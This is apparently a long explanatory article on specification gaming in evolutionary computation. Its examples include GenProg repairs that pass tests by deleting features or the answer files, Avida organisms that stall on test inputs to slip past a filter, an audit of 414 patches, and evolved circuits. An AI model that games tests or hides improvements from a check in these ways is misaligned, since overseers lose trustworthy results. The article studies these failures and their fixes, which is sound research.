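Weimer and colleagues showed the effect of omitting such a test by running GenProg on a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. With six old tests, including one POST request, GenProg closed the hole and kept the feature. When they removed the POST test and ran GenProg again, the new repair earned a perfect score but disabled POST requests altogether, and the server answered every one with an error message. Repairs to other programs also earned perfect scores while removing features, though the researchers had not set this up. GenProg fixed an infinite loop in a tool that tidies source code by removing its handling of one style of comment, and fixed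 a game by removing the line that located each player's saved preferences.

It is debatable whether such repairs are exploits. Weimer and colleagues considered the crippled web server a reasonable quick fix, since it was at least safe from attack. In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe a repair to the web language PHP that closed a security hole but disabled a rarely used kind of text replacement. To check whether the loss mattered in practice, they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests and found that the share of replies that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They also concede that tests only partly describe what a program should do, so it is always possible to write a program that satisfies the tests but not the full, unwritten description. Other researchers have audited GenProg's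 patches to see how many were of this kind.

### Empty lists, missing files and sleeping programs

Some of GenProg's other results are less debatable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that no number in the output was larger than the one after it. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order.

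The tests were meant to measure sorting, but they didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which sorting also requires. Lehman and colleagues observe that people write tests with human programmers in mind, and no human programmer would hand in a sorting program that throws away its input. Discarding the input may be the easiest change for GenProg's mutations to make. A copied statement that makes the program finish early could be enough.

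In another experiment, the fitness function scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran. The test software treated a missing file as a perfect match, so it gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

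Selection did not build up this exploit step by step, because the candidate that deleted the files gained no advantage over the other candidates, which also got perfect scores. Weimer and colleagues warned in 2009 that a program that removes a temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the computer. GenProg only rearranges existing code, so the program under repair presumably already contained a command to delete something, and a mutation changed what it deleted.

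The evidence for this story is first-hand but informal. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to work on repairing assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a computer translates a program. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) reported that work in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* but did not mention the incident. They said they ran candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, because a mutated program could do almost anything. They also left out two programs because the tests did not confine badly behaved variants well enough. A virtual machine protects the real computer but not answer files stored inside it with the candidates. The story appears in the slides of a 2013 conference talk by Weimer, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, and all three researchers co-authored the collection by Lehman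 and colleagues.

A mutated program may loop forever, so the experimenters limited how much processor time each candidate could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. The limit was meant to catch programs that would never finish, but these programs never reached it because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

But a program that sleeps forever also produces no output, and neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues explain how it would pass a test of its results. It may have scored well because of another weakness in the tests, or it may have escaped the time limit and scored nothing. Weimer's slides list it beside programs that emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected them of sending spam, and programs that used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. Neither behavior looks likely to raise a score.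 Blind variation produces many odd programs, and they are exploits only if their odd behavior raises their scores. The sleeping programs are therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than the empty list.

Weimer proposed checking whether a program that does nothing, loops forever or always crashes could pass a given test. Some real tests fail this check. An empty program will pass a test that only requires finishing within ten seconds, or one that only checks that the output doesn't contain some forbidden text. The check for crashes also came from experience. GenProg once evolved programs that always crashed, because its test software and PHP's interpreted an error code differently, so a crash registered as a success.

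### A pattern in the order of the items

The networks that alternated between eating and refusing came from a study of memory. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tested whether networks divided into modules would be better at learning new skills without losing old ones. Each simulated agent met a series of items several times, and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The experimenters changed which items were poisonous in every generation, so that agents could not inherit the answers and would have to learn them during their lives.

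The experimenters had closed off one shortcut but left another open, because food and poison always alternated. Lehman and colleagues report that the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs. These networks reversed whatever their most recent reward had been, which was enough to eat every second item.

This strategy can outscore even perfect learning. Suppose there are eight items, four of them poisonous, and an agent can identify poison only by tasting it. A perfect learner still makes four mistakes, one for each poisonous item. An agent that alternates makes at most one mistake, at the start, and needs to remember only one fact. The score was meant to measure what an agent had learned about the items, but an agent could get full marks just by alternating. Charles Ofria's simulated organisms, which passed a test by not replicating during it, also relied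 on a regularity that the experimenter had left in the test.

### A lens and a landscape

The organisers of the 1990 International Lens Design Conference set a puzzle called the monochromatic quartet. According to Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, entrants had to design the best lens they could with a focal length of 100 millimetres, a speed of f/3 and a field of view of 15 degrees, using four pieces of a common glass called BK7. The best lens is normally the one that produces the sharpest image. Designers measure sharpness by tracing rays through the lens on a computer and calculating how far they miss the point where they should meet. The conference received 44 designs, and the top five were so similar that people suspected the entrants had found the best possible design.

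Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) later applied evolution to the puzzle and entered the work, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, in a contest for evolved designs that rival human ones. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved lens was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary search had identified as probably the best. It obeyed every rule of the puzzle, but one of its four pieces of glass was more than 20 metres thick, even though a 100-millimetre lens at f/3 has an opening only about 33 millimetres across.

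The rules did not limit thickness, and human entrants had also used some of that freedom. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) describes one solution, based on existing photographic and microchip-printing lenses, and says that the design is not practical but that the problem did not require it to be. As with the five-in-a-row player, whether the evolved lens counts as an exploit depends on what the task was. It is an exploit only if the aim was a lens that somebody could make.

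Marc Schoenauer, a French computer scientist, used evolution to try to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function, a standard one in geology, scored each proposed layout of rocks by how well the recorded waves lined up after accounting for that layout. The evolved layouts scored very highly, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take them for solutions.

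Different underground layouts can produce the same echoes. An echo that returns after two seconds may have come from a layer two kilometres down, through rock that carries sound at two kilometres per second, or from three kilometres down, through rock that carries it at three. More microphones rule out some possibilities, but a layout with many adjustable pieces can still be arranged in many ways that fit the recordings. The score measured only agreement with the echoes, while geologists also want a layout that natural processes could have produced. When they draw the candidates themselves, they apply that condition without having to write it down.

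### Simpler than the task, or never forbidden

Lehman and colleagues remarked that a loophole is often the simpler route, and most of these cases fit that pattern. A tall block is simpler than a pair of legs, and a network with almost no connections is simpler than one that can learn eight foods. GenProg's short searches show why simplicity matters so much. The average successful run in 2009 tested about 37 variants, and the repairs, once trimmed, averaged four lines. Schulte and colleagues found that a single swap of two instructions was sometimes enough. A search that short can reach only small changes, so if a small change passes the tests and the true repair is large, the search will nearly always find the small change first.

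Lehman and colleagues draw this generalisation from a collection of stories and do not measure how many mutations separated each exploit, or each intended solution, from the starting population. It is also easy to call a trick simple once someone has explained it, and they warn about hindsight in a related context. Two of the cases don't fit the generalisation at all. A 20-metre lens has as many surfaces and thicknesses as an ordinary four-piece lens, but one of the values is far outside the usual range. Schoenauer's piles of rock were, if anything, more complicated than real strata.

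No expert had thought to forbid the lens, the rocks or the empty list. Lehman and colleagues explain that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts hold without stating it. A lens designer does not write "less than a metre thick" in a specification for other lens designers, because none of them would propose a thicker one. As in Punch's search for carbon molecules, mutation is not limited to designs an expert would propose, so the unwritten conditions have no effect on the search unless someone adds them to the score.

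Taylor and Massey thought a sufficiently careful fitness function could presumably detect every unwanted behaviour and give it a low score. But they had turned to evolution so they could describe a behaviour in general terms and let the computer work out the details, and each condition they added to the score was a detail they had to work out themselves.

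## What happened when experimenters closed the loopholes?

A researcher who finds an exploit usually changes the evaluator and runs the evolution again. Often the exploit disappears, but sometimes another takes its place. Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, had to change his evaluator twice to stop a population of digital organisms from improving.

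### Three rounds with Avida

The organisms lived in Avida, a program in which each organism is a list of computer commands that copies itself, occasionally with mutations. This open-ended system has no explicit fitness function, but experimenters can influence which organisms copy themselves fastest. They feed numbers to the organisms and speed up the replication of any organism that processes the numbers in a rewarded way, for example by adding two of them. The magazine Discover (2005) describes an early experiment in which organisms that at first could do nothing with numbers evolved to add them within six months.

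Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They might evolve genomes that mutations damage less, but they also replicate faster when they perform tasks. To study the first effect alone, he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Lehman and colleagues explain that his system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population, even if it was much slower, because Ofria was also studying harmful mutations.

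Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria realised that the test environment supplied the same numbers every time. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. Their measured rate was zero, so the system kept them. In the normal environment, where the numbers varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then made the test draw its numbers from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. They could have done this without their own source of randomness, for example by performing a task only when the first number they received was larger than the second, which happens about half the time.

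Suppose a task doubles an organism's speed, and 100 new mutants each perform it half the time. In the test, the system deletes the 50 or so that perform the task, and the other 50 survive. Back in the normal environment, the survivors perform the task half the time and replicate on average 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary organism. If ordinary organisms double in number every unit of time, 100 of them become 100 × 2^*t* after *t* units, while the 50 survivors become 50 × 2^(1.5*t*). The survivors catch up after two units, and after ten they are 16 times as numerous. A mutant that always performed the task would replicate even faster, but the system would delete it during the test.

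Later mutations in the same family trigger new tests, so the family keeps losing members. Let *p* be how often the organisms perform the task, *b* the factor by which it speeds them up, and *U* the share of offspring that carry a new mutation. If the system compares each mutant with the slow rate at which its parent passed, then for every surviving offspring of an ordinary organism the family leaves

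(1 + *p*(*b* − 1)) × (1 − *Up*)

With *p* = ½, *b* = 2 and *U* = ½, this is 1.125, so the family still spreads. If every offspring carried a mutation, it would be 0.75 and the family would die out. For small values of *p*, the trick is advantageous whenever *b* − 1 is greater than *U*. Testing each mutant ten times would raise that threshold about tenfold, so a task would have to speed up replication at least sixfold when *U* is ½. Repeated tests might therefore have closed the loophole for modest rewards, but they would have required ten times as much computing.

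Ofria instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The earlier versions had tested a mutant at one point in its life, so it could replicate slowly during the test and quickly afterwards. Tracking the lineage worked because it measured the replication that actually spreads a genome, so an organism could not benefit from replicating faster without the increase being measured.

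### What the organisms' genomes contained

Ofria told Discover that the organisms "said, 'Let's play dead'", and the later account also describes them as recognising the test. The behaviour requires neither recognition nor a decision to play dead. Avida's command language includes comparisons, which make an organism carry out or skip its next command depending on the numbers it holds. A comparison in the right place could make an organism replicate with most numbers and stall with a few. Such a genome responds to certain numbers but contains no representation of a test, of Ofria, or of what happens to organisms that fail. If the same numbers had appeared in the normal environment, the organism would have stalled there too.

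Stalling brings no advantage by itself, so it is less obvious how it could spread. It probably did so by protecting other mutations. A mutation that makes an organism stall on the test numbers does it almost no harm in normal life, and the organism passes the test because it looks slower than its parent. Its descendants also stall in the test, so any that acquire a mutation that makes them faster still pass, while the system deletes ordinary organisms with the same mutation. Stalling then spreads along with the improvements it hides.

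Neither account shows an evolved genome, so this reconstruction is unconfirmed. The accounts also differ about what the organisms did. In 2005 Ofria said they stopped processing numbers during the test, but in the 2018 version they stopped replicating. Either behavior would have let them pass the test, but the first might be easier to evolve. A task routine that happened to give wrong answers for the test numbers would lose the reward only during the test, so the organism wouldn't need separate code to check for those numbers. Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither gives the number of runs or how many generations each round took.

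### Checking and watching

Ofria noticed the problem because he was recording replication rates in the normal environment as well as in the test. Other experimenters have relied on automatic checks or on looking at the winners. Taylor and Massey used both methods. They automatically stopped creatures that were about to explode, and they looked at their runs after a few generations and continued only those in which interesting creatures seemed to be evolving.

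An automatic check catches only failures that leave a sign the programmer expected, such as an impossibly high velocity. Cheney's vibrating robots moved quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough to exceed a speed limit. A person watching would see at once that something was odd, as Krcah did with his somersaulting poles, but nobody can watch 30,000 tests. Watching only the winners reveals that a run has gone wrong after it has already used the computing time.

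### The reality gap

Researchers who want a controller for a physical robot have a better check, because they can try it on the robot. Controllers evolved in simulation often do much worse on the real robot, a loss roboticists call the reality gap.

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) compared simulated and real performance on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor swung back and forth in a regular wave. Two numbers between 0 and 1 controlled the whole gait, one setting how far the joints leaned from their central position and the other setting the size of the swing. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real robot. The standard deviation on the real robot was 425 millimetres, larger than the average, so some gaits transferred much better than others.

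With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map nearly every possible gait. They ran 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks of high fitness, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak, and the two maps shared only a small area of high fitness. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and small errors had large effects on gaits in which the robot was often off balance. Yet many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. The algorithm could have selected one of these, but nothing in its fitness function favoured them over gaits that worked only in simulation.

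A reality gap can appear even when evolution has not exploited a particular bug. A simulator with small random errors would score some gaits too high and others too low, and an algorithm that keeps the highest scores would tend to pick the gaits scored too high. Mouret and colleagues write that engineers, by contrast, usually know roughly where their simulation tools are wrong and avoid relying on them there.

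### Making the simulator's details useless

An obvious remedy is to make the simulator more accurate, but that takes more computing time, and no simulator is completely accurate. Another is to add noise so that a controller cannot depend on small details of the simulation. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulation from measurements of the robot and evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the level measured on the real robot, and five times with double that level.

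The researchers then scored each network out of ten on how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. With realistic noise, the average scores were 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for approaching the lamp. Without noise they were 6.2 and 5.6, and with double noise 6.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and come from the people who built the simulation, and five runs is a small sample, but the individual failures are informative.

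In one run without noise, the simulated robot circled the room indefinitely by always turning through exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same amount twice, so it drifted off this route and hit things, because the network ignored the sensors on one side. One of the double-noise networks failed because evolution had instead exploited the noise added to the simulator. This network used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, the light on both sensors was slightly too weak to register, but in simulation random fluctuations often pushed both readings high enough to drive the robot forward. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the real robot jittered from side to side, made slow progress and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

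Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the noise had failed because it took the same form in every trial. Jakobi's remedy was to change the simulator itself from one trial to the next. The first step was to choose a "base set" of interactions between robot and world that were enough for the task and that the simulator modelled reasonably well. Everything else in the simulator was an "implementation aspect", with no reliable counterpart in reality. Jakobi varied the implementation aspects so widely between trials that a controller could score well consistently only by ignoring them, and varied the base set a little so that controllers also had to tolerate its inaccuracies.

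Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and at the junction must turn towards the side where the light was. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and used two straight corridors instead of a T-shaped maze. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This reproduced the wall ahead and the space on either side, but it put a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. The program therefore varied what the sensors registered from that part of the wall, giving maximum readings in some trials, low readings in others and random readings in the rest. It also varied the corridors' width (between 13 and 23 centimetres) and length, the length of the lit section, and the robot's starting angle.

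Each network's fitness was its average over ten trials, with a bonus of 100 points in each trial for turning the right way. A network that relied on maximum readings from the wall behind it would turn correctly in the third of trials that gave those readings and at random in the rest, earning an average bonus of about 67 points. A network that ignored the wall could earn 100, so averaging put the unreliable trick at a disadvantage. Ofria also randomised a test, but his organisms needed to pass it only once per mutation, so a trick that worked half the time was good enough.

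The run simulated 45 million seconds of driving, or more than 17 months, in about four hours. Jakobi then put a typical evolved network on a real Khepera and ran it through the maze 60 times, with corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. It performed the task satisfactorily all 60 times, even in the narrowest corridor, which was outside the range used in the simulation. This is strong evidence about that one network, but weaker evidence about how often the method works.

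The method also depends on the experimenter identifying the implementation aspects, which Jakobi admits can be "subtle and hard to spot". Too much variation can stop evolution from finding any good controller. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the method had some success with a walking robot, but object that it gives no general rule for what to vary or by how much, and that the choice is hard for legged robots.

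### Selecting for agreement with the robot

The transferability approach of Mouret, Koos and Doncieux uses a few tests on the real robot to learn where the simulator is accurate. It then selects for gaits that are both fast in simulation and likely to behave the same way in reality.

The algorithm kept 40 candidate gaits for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, it picked the gait that differed most from the others. The researchers ran that gait on the robot and scored its transferability by how much the robot's path differed from the simulated one. For untested gaits, the algorithm estimated the score by averaging the known scores, giving more weight to gaits that behaved similarly in simulation. It judged similarity by three features: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. At the end, the researchers took the fastest simulated gait whose estimated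 transferability was above a set threshold.

Predicting the simulator's errors is often easier than predicting the robot's speed directly. Predicting the speed requires learning the mechanics of a walking robot from a handful of tests, whereas a simple rule can often identify the simulator's failures. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height is enough to exclude them. A limit on frequency would similarly have excluded Sims's twitching swimmers.

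With about ten tests on the robot, this method produced gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, they went further than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included evolving directly on the robot with 20 tests and adjusting the best gait from simulation on the robot. The researchers ran each method at least ten times, and the difference was statistically significant. The method traded some speed for reliability, so its gaits covered less distance than the best in the simulator and the best on the robot, which both covered about 1,500 millimetres.

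The estimate is part of the evaluator and can be wrong too. A gait unlike any of those tested gets roughly the average of the known scores, which may be far too favorable. Testing the most unusual gait in the population helps because it uses the robot's few tests where the estimate has the least data. The approach also needs a trustworthy test to compare with the simulator, and Punch's search for new carbon molecules had nothing equivalent to running the robot in the laboratory.

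### Which repairs held

Most experimenters did not use a general method. They repaired the fault they had found and tried again.

| Exploit | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's towers gained speed by falling over | Let each creature settle before scoring began | Exploit ended |
| NERO's robots walked up walls | Fixed the game engine | Robots walked around walls |
| Cheney's small robots vibrated across the ground | Added damping, raised the minimum size, changed the time-step rule | Movement became more realistic |
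| Networks alternated between eating and refusing | Shuffled the items | Exploit ended |
| Taylor and Massey's swimmers pushed once and drifted | Gave later movement more weight | Some improvement, but many runs still got stuck |
| Krcah's towers scored for standing still | Scored the block that started lowest | Tall poles somersaulted |
| Avida organisms stalled on the test numbers | Randomised the numbers | Organisms performed tasks part of the time |
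| Avida organisms performed tasks part of the time | Tracked replication along lineages | Exploit ended |
| Punch's carbon atoms shared one point | Forbade atoms to coincide | A new exploit appeared and the physicists left |

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour "eventually" stopped all of GenProg's exploits, which suggests that some took more than one attempt to stop.

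The successful repairs mostly removed the error or regularity on which the exploit depended. Once the items came in random order, networks had no pattern left to follow. Krcah, by contrast, replaced one imperfect measure of jumping with another, which had its own loophole. The carbon project falls between these cases, because the ban on coinciding atoms corrected a real error but left at least one other that evolution could exploit.

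The table probably makes repairs look more successful than they were. Experimenters generally stopped looking once the results seemed reasonable, so a repair that replaced an obvious exploit with a subtle one would appear here as a success. People are also less likely to tell anecdotes about projects they abandoned in frustration.

### Why a patch can be enough

Once the wall-climbing bug in NERO was fixed, the wiggle no longer scored well and selection stopped favouring it. The evolutionary algorithm keeps no record of why the wiggle had scored well, so it does not concentrate its search on walls, as a human player who remembered climbing them might. Another way up could still evolve, but only if mutation happens to produce it.

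A patch can work without closing every loophole, as long as the remaining ones are hard to reach. Suppose each mutation an exploit needs occurs in one in a thousand offspring. In a run that tests 30,000 offspring, an exploit that needs one such mutation will turn up about 30 times. If the patch leaves only exploits that need three of these mutations at once, the chance falls to one in a billion per offspring, or about one in 33,000 for the whole run. The real chance is somewhat higher because harmless mutations can accumulate one at a time, but such a patch might still work for years of ordinary use.

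The protection disappears if part of the exploit raises fitness by itself, because cumulative selection can then collect the three mutations one at a time. Avida's organisms could evolve an exploit this way after Ofria randomised the test, because performing a task even occasionally gave them some extra speed. A patch may also fail in a longer search or a larger population. If the experimenter continues from the old population, the genomes still contain most of the old exploit, and a small change may adapt it to the new rules.

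Some patches add a new test, and selection then favors candidates that pass it. A filter that deletes suspicious candidates does this, as would a reviewer added to evolution driven by a language model, whereas fixing a bug in a game engine does not. Ofria's test was a filter of this kind from the start. It deleted the improvements it could detect, so only undetected ones spread.

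## How common are exploits, and how are they told apart from inventions?

The stories so far show that artificial evolution exploits its evaluators, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues call their 32 anecdotes, picked from 90 submissions, a "greatest hits" collection. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many experiments the researchers they contacted had run. Ninety surprises would be 9% of 1,000 experiments but less than 0.1% of 100,000. Even then, we would have a rate of surprises, not exploits, because more than half of the headings in the collection cover other kinds of surprises.

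The sample is also biased in two directions. The organisers asked for surprising stories and chose the best, so they were unlikely to include an unremarkable case, such as a robot that gained 2% from a rounding error. Lehman and colleagues also argue that most cases are never published, because researchers conventionally publish only their final, successful experiments, reviewers often object to anything else, and an exploit usually has little to do with the paper's question. They think digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often through a gap between what they meant to select and what they did select.

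Because the collection favors good stories, it probably exaggerates how spectacular exploits are. It probably also understates how many there have been, because publishing habits keep some from being reported, and it can't include exploits that nobody noticed.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. That could produce a rate of surprise, but not a rate of exploits, because valid results can also be surprising and some exploits go unnoticed. In their sequel, Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI but don't give a rate either. They have opened a public repository for further anecdotes, but collecting more of them won't show how common exploits are.

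### An audit of 414 patches

Counting exploits properly requires checking every result in a fixed set. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) did this for the program-repair system GenProg in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. In 2012, GenProg's developers had reported that it repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large, real programs, and they had released the patches and tests. There were 414 patches because GenProg had often repaired the same bug in several separate runs.

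Qi and colleagues reran the tests, then examined every patch that passed. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminated the bug.

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The 304 implausible patches all came from two programs, PHP and an image library called libtiff. Most of libtiff's test scripts didn't check the image, only the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, normally zero if all went well. PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran the script on the same patched copy of PHP that it was supposed to test. A bad patch could therefore make the script stop early and return zero. GenProg's software also counted some crashes as successes. The PHP fault was a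 bug in the evaluator, while libtiff's scripts are closer to a fitness loophole.

Another 105 patches passed every test but did not fix the bug. Typically, the only test that used a feature failed because the feature was faulty, and the patch removed the feature. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit from the function or program. Deleting code is sometimes the right repair, and for one of the two bugs that GenProg fixed correctly, the human developers had also only removed a condition. But one set of patches removed a check for oversized numbers from libtiff, which reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Others left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

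Of the 55 bugs GenProg was reported to have repaired, 53 (96%) had not been repaired. This rate covers one system on one set of bugs, and only results that had already passed GenProg's checks. Qi and colleagues also point out that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes developers had made to a program's behaviour.

They then corrected the test software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the runs that had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have built the right patch. Another repair system, SPR, can make a wider range of changes, including correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. If a search cannot reach any real solution, every perfect score it finds must be an exploit,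 so a very high exploit rate may reflect the limits of the search as much as the weakness of the tests.

Systems that don't use evolution also had a high rate. Qi and colleagues built one called Kali, which does little except remove functionality, trying fewer than 1,700 changes per bug in a fixed order. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, slightly more than GenProg on both counts. They also audited 120 patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and found 44 plausible and four correct.

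Two of the auditors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had built SPR, so they had a competing system to promote. But the auditors supplied a test that exposes the fault in each incorrect patch they analysed, so anyone can check their verdicts, and GenProg's own developers had chosen the bugs. Qi and colleagues also cite a separate study of Java programs, in which other researchers examined 42 plausible patches from GenProg, Kali and a third system and judged only eight to be undoubtedly correct.

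### Images that fooled classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, provide another kind of count, across a thousand targets. Their evaluator was an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a confidence score for each of a set of categories it might belong to. The evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. It repeatedly picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the result through the classifier. If the new image scored higher than the current best in any category, it replaced that image.

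The researchers hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. In one version of the experiment, the genotype was a small network that calculated a colour for each position in the image. Such networks tend to produce symmetry and repeated patterns, and people had already used them to breed recognisable pictures on Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose the parents by eye.

Every run against a classifier trained on handwritten digits took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that it labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, a well-known classifier with 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the genotype listed every pixel separately, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images resembling static reached 99% for 45 categories. With the pattern-making genotype, the median was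 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence in real photographs. These figures describe classifiers from the early 2010s.

Many of the images contained features typical of their category, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier learns what distinguishes each category from the others, so an image can score highly without containing a whole object. They also tried the images on a second network with the same design but a different random starting point. It gave about 64% of the AlexNet-type images the same label, so many of them did not depend on the quirks of a single network.

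Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the fooling images as a separate category. With the digit classifier, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. With AlexNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new category. It had learned to detect the style of image the genotype produces, so it would also have rejected many of the pictures the researchers had hoped for.

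The researchers entered some of their evolved images in a juried exhibition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum. According to Lehman and colleagues, the jury accepted about a third of the submissions and gave awards to about a fifth, including the evolved piece. An image that counts as an exploit when the aim is a picture of a baseball can therefore be a success when the aim is abstract art.

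### A circuit that timed a signal without a clock

Evolution can also find surprising solutions that do exactly what the experimenter wanted. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip, without a simulator whose physics could be wrong. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the chip as a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip.

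The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or off-chip components, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses each cell in a few billionths of a second, but even one cycle of the higher tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

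Each candidate heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up its output voltage. If *A* is the total for the low tone and *B* the total for the high one, fitness was proportional to

|*k*₁*A* − *k*₂*B*|

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants very close to each other. They were needed because of an exploit. A useless circuit that simply copies its input to its output should score zero, but the instrument responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with equal constants this circuit got a small positive score. Evolution then became stuck on it. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying scored zero.

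With that correction, the same kind of search found a circuit that switched cleanly between the two voltages. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

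The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it evolved. It made mistakes when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

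Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's paper raises this only as a possibility and does not report a test on a second chip. Thompson wanted to know what evolution could do with the physics of real silicon, so for him the circuit was an invention, but a manufacturer who needed the same design to work on thousands of chips might have to reject it. To solve this, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

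### The oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell, also working with real hardware, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuits had ten transistors and were meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so selection had nothing to improve at first. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

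Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits also rose when someone brought a hand close.

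The radio is an exploit when judged as an oscillator. It scored well because the fitness function rewarded amplification, and it would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched off the computers. Bird and Layzell were more interested in it as a sensor. In a simulation, the programmer has to decide in advance which signals a circuit can detect. Nobody had planned for these circuits to detect radio waves, and a simulation without radio waves could not have produced such circuits.

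The real oscillators were fragile too. Some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In a typical circuit, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. These circuits did the intended task under test conditions, but they were too unreliable to sell.

### Suspicious results that were correct

Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a device that outputs whichever of its data inputs its address inputs select. The system evolved a set of rules that scored perfectly but seemed too small to do the job. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation and tried the rules on every possible input. Lehman and colleagues report that every answer was correct.

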